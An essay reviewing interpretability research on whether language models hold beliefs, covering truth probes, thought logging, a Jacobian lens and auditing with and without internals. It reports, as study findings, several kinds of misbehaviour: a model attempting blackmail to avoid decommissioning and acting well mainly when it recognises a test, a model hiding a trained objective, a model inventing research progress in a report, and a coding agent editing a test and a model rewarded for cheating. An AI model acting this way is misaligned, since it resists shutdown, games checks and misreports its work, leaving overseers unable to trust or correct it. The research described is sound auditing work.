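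A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because researchers can test it only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did very well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even if the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe that detected only whether "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together would fail this way, because they belong together in the negated sentence too.

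Coherence means that the representation treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as equivalent, and also handles combinations of sentences consistently. Burns and colleagues used a version of this condition to look for beliefs in 2022. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts, which is an advantage. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Burns and colleagues' method also failed when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations. They argue that too many other properties satisfy coherence, including being true in some imaginary world.

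Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition partly because it is useful to researchers. A model that kept track of the truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could use a probe trained on geography to find out what it believed about medicine.

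Later researchers have repaired some of the failures. According to Friedman and Duede, Marks and Tegmark found a clear truth direction in sufficiently large models that carried over from one set of sentences to another. Bürger and colleagues concluded that models have two such directions, a general one and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. This would explain why the early probes failed. Suppose a true affirmative sentence moves the activations by +1 along both directions, while a true negated sentence moves them by +1 along the general direction and −1 along the other. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell the two directions apart, because they always match. If it gives the general direction a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 2, a true affirmative sentence scores 3, but a true negated one scores −1, so the probe classifies it as false.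 Training on both kinds of sentence lets the probe learn to ignore the second direction.

Use means that the representation guides what the model writes in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model had been using this representation as a belief, it might now tell someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test of this kind. They asked a model whether a statement was true, changed the activations that seemed to encode its truth, and checked whether the model became less likely to answer correctly.

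A more thorough test would require knowing what the model wants. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would write different things. Looking inside therefore doesn't solve the problem that beliefs produce behaviour only together with desires.

A representation could meet all four conditions fairly well and still not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that imagining also represents the world, but that being false is a defect only in a belief. If the coding agent is writing a story about a faulty test, it may need to represent the test as faulty throughout, keep this consistent, and use it in every sentence. To distinguish this from belief, a researcher would have to check whether the same representation still guides the agent when it moves from writing the story to editing files.

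Like Goldstein and Levinstein, Herrmann and Levinstein expect to learn more from a model's internals than from its behaviour. They mention that we can't pay a model to report its credences honestly, and that models don't plan over long periods. The second point is much weaker now that coding agents work through long tasks and leave extensive records.

### From concepts to a log of attitudes

Chalmers calls the search for a system's attitudes "propositional interpretability", and distinguishes it from finding out which concepts are active. A researcher who finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active can't tell from that alone whether the model is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". She also needs to know the model's attitude to the proposition, because the model might only be supposing it for the sake of argument.

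Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, a system that takes the facts about an AI system's computation and lists its attitudes as they change. For a system playing chess, the log might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. For the coding agent, an entry recording a credence of 0.8 that the test is faulty would help the programmer decide whether the edit was a repair. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that the test is faulty arguably also believes that the test is faulty or the moon is square, along with endless other claims of this kind. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active or most important. An extended log would also give the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

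Existing methods provide parts of such a log. A probe can detect a proposition, but only one that the researcher has thought of and trained it to find. To train it, she needs to know when the proposition is true, which is easy for an Othello board but hard for most questions people want to ask. Probes also find states that resemble beliefs, and it isn't obvious how to train one to find goals without already knowing what the model's goals are.

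Sparse auto-encoders, which don't need a list of concepts in advance, are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large stock. The largest auto-encoder in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features. Only around a hundred were active at a time, and just under half of the features seemed interpretable. One feature responded to sycophancy. It might reflect a trait of the model rather than a concept the model was using, since someone can flatter without thinking about flattery.

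Feng and colleagues have combined concepts into propositions on a small scale. They trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to find which name the model had linked to which country. With these probes, they could tell that the model represented Greg as living in Italy. Chalmers considers this promising but far from a method that could find propositions nobody had anticipated. He expects thought logging to take decades.

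### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede disagree with the starting point of this research, mainly because current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. They argue that acceptance, like belief, can be accurate, fairly coherent and useful in many tasks, so researchers have to rely on behaviour in varied contexts to tell the two apart.

They also worry that researchers project their own concepts onto a model. In work on Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled tiles by colour (black or white) or by owner (the current player or the opponent). Similarly, a researcher who labels sentences "true" and "false" may find a representation of what experts widely believe rather than of truth. For the coding agent, a probe for "faulty test" might instead detect tests that disagree with the specification, or tests the user has complained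 about.

Behaviour can also change how we interpret an internal finding. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it may settle on "hat" as the final word while a rival rhyme, "cat", continues to affect what it writes. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as evidence that the model hasn't committed to "hat" as someone with an intention would. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a Plan B in mind and carry out Plan A in a way that leaves it open. The influence of "cat" fits both readings, so we would learn more by making "hat" impossible and seeing whether the model switches smoothly to "cat".

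They take their general argument from a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish use weak electric fields to locate objects, and they adjust these fields when they meet to avoid jamming one another. Scientists studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They understood only after watching fish catch prey that such broad signals were mainly for communication, while prey produced signals that reached only a small part of the body. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

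This is a good argument for studying behaviour before deciding what to look for inside. But the scientists then found a mechanism inside the fish, and watching the fish hunt for longer would not have been a substitute. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals can produce important results, and claim only that it isn't the largest part of the explanation. Cappelen and Dever go further and consider it neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a system's mental states. Their example of a speaker whose grammar module is usually inactive shows that a snapshot of active mechanisms can miss something important. This problem is smaller for a researcher who examines the system over many sentences, including those in which the module is active.

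Friedman and Duede want "severe" tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. This standard applies equally to evidence from inside the system. The early truth probes failed a fairly severe test when researchers added negated sentences.

### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic, describes a new way to read activations. Anthropic's July 2026 summary, *A global workspace in language models*, compares the representations the method finds to the thoughts that people can describe and reason with, unlike the processing that controls their posture or breathing.

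The method, called the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations h(layer) changes the activations in the final layer, h(final). They averaged this effect over text positions and a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(layer).

Multiplying an activation by J predicts its typical effect on the final layer. The network's usual last step then turns the result into a score for each word. Because J is an average, the scores reflect what the activation would tend to make the model say across many contexts.

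For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" scored highly, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated middle step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

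Exchanging animals worked at earlier layers than exchanging numbers, so the model seems to have identified the animal before working out how many legs it has. If the "spider" direction had already contained some of the answer, "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth in the network.

A single direction can also affect the answers to several kinds of question. When the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. We expect a belief to have this sort of flexible use, but the replacements often failed. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

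Another experiment makes it harder to say what the model believes. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French" while it read a question about the passage. When asked what language the passage was in, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A researcher would infer from the answers that the model took the passage to be French, but from the continuation that it took it to be Spanish. A representation that controls what a language model reports may therefore not control everything it does with the same information. Similarly, people may follow a rule of grammar that they would state wrongly.

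The lens also leaves out much of what Chalmers wants to log. The researchers describe its output as a bag of concepts. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", we don't know how the model has combined them. The model might be judging that spiders have eight legs or only wondering whether they do. The lens is limited to concepts that have a single token, so it gives only hints of others. We can learn a good deal from the lens about which concepts a model is reasoning with, but much less about what the model believes.

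The researchers take no position on whether any of this involves experience. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes contributions from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the human brain that inspired much of the work.

### Investigating with and without internals

An auditor with black-box access sees only what a model does, while one with white-box access can also examine its activations. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether teams with each kind of access could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to believe that the programs that scored its answers had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and to satisfy those biases while hiding that it was doing so.

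The Anthropic researchers later applied their lens to this model. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a similar model without the hidden objective. A black-box auditor would learn almost nothing from a correct answer to that question. She might notice the model adding chocolate to banana bread, but she would need many such observations to guess what connected them.

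The comparison slightly overstates how useful the lens is, since the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor would have had to pick them out from a list that also contained words such as "chat" and "assistant". Even then, the auditor couldn't tell from the words whether the model wants high scores or believes something about scoring programs without caring what score it gets. The chocolate is better evidence that the model wants something, and the words found with the lens suggest what it wants.

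A blackmail experiment shows more directly how looking inside a model can change a conclusion. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could read a company's emails and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to decommission the model that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. A black-box auditor could conclude that the model often recognised the test, but not how it would have acted if it hadn't.

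The researchers then removed the directions for nearly thirty words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model then called the scenario a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. It still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds. So its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Removing the directions may also have impaired the model's judgement in other ways. An auditor could look for the same effect without changing the activations by making the scenario more realistic, but she might never make it realistic enough.

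Internals can also help explain a puzzling response. During an audit, Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress. Someone reading only the text could think that the model had overlooked the results or was hiding bad news. But while the model was reading them, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for an attempt to manipulate it. That would explain why it left them out, but not why it invented something else.

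The lens may detect a preference that a model's answer conceals. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then began its answer for it with the option it had rejected. In 88 percent of cases, it went on to argue for that option. But just after the unwanted choice, the word "BUT" scored much higher in the lens than when they began the answer with the preferred option or with a factual mistake. Something in the model still registered a conflict with its earlier choice, even though its behaviour suggested that the original preference was weak. This isn't yet evidence that the model wanted the option it first chose, which would require showing that the conflict affects what it does when it is free to choose.

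In another case, researchers trained a model on documents about cheating on programming tests, then rewarded it on programming tasks until it cheated often. When it began to answer an ordinary request, such as writing a program to check credit card numbers, the lens listed words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". But these words were already prominent after the model had trained on the documents, before it was rewarded for cheating. They may have reflected what it had learned about cheating as much as any intention to cheat. An auditor should treat such a reading as a reason to investigate, and look for confirmation in the model's behaviour.

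### Whether behaviour comes first

Every internal label in these experiments depends partly on behaviour. The Jacobian lens labels an activation with the words it tends to make a model write, and steering identifies a state by its effect on the output. Truth probes get their labels from facts about the world, but they establish only that a state carries information about truth. Chalmers notes that most theories of mental content appeal to the information a state carries, to the way the system uses it, or to both. The state is a belief only if the system also uses it in the right way, and we need to observe its behaviour to see that.

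An internal reading can still sometimes be better evidence than behaviour. People first judged temperature by how things felt, and they would never have trusted a thermometer that disagreed with their senses about ice and boiling water. But once they had a good thermometer, they could use it to correct their senses when a metal railing felt colder than a wooden one. Similarly, researchers can establish what a direction means from thousands of ordinary outputs and then use it to question a single unusual one. When Opus 4.5 failed to mention its search results, the lens was better evidence of how it had interpreted them than its silence was.

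A defender of Dennett could accept all this. The reading of an internal state is informative only because the same state affects what the model says and does elsewhere. So behaviour may come first in determining what the labels mean, even if internal states are sometimes better evidence about a particular case. A representationalist would add that two systems with the same behaviour could still have different beliefs.

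How much the programmer would gain from looking inside the coding agent depends on what she wants to know.

| Claim about the agent | What behaviour alone can support | What internals could add |
|---|---|---|
| It will probably edit this test again | Strong support from repeated runs | Little |
| It relies on the claim that the test is faulty | Good support from varied tasks and changed evidence | Whether one state lies behind all of them |
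| It believes the claim and doesn't merely accept it | Some support from changing context and evidence | Little with current probes |
| It wants a pass more than correct code | Good support, unless it behaves well because it recognises tests | Signs of plans it doesn't mention |
| It silently recognised an evaluation | Weak support | A great deal |
| Its credence that the test is faulty is 0.8 and not 0.2 | None from its choices, if its values can vary to compensate | Possibly decisive evidence |

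In the last row, the believer and the doubter make the same choices because the doubter's unusual values make up for its lower credence. Suppose a researcher found a direction in the agent's activations that tracked its confidence in the same way on every topic. She could tell the agent that a bag contains eight red marbles and two blue ones, and measure how far along this direction its activations lie for "the next marble will be red". She could then repeat the measurement for a bag with two red marbles and eight blue ones. The agent is probably the believer if its activations for "the test is faulty" match the first measurement, and probably the doubter if they match the second.

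A sceptic could reply that the agent's credences about marbles might also be distorted, with its values about marbles compensating. Nothing inside the agent would strictly rule this out, so the researcher would still need some of Davidson's charity. But she would need it only for the marbles, where the right credence is obvious, and not for the test, where it is in dispute. The truth probes described above mainly sort sentences into true and false, so someone would first have to show that distance along a probe's direction measures the model's confidence.
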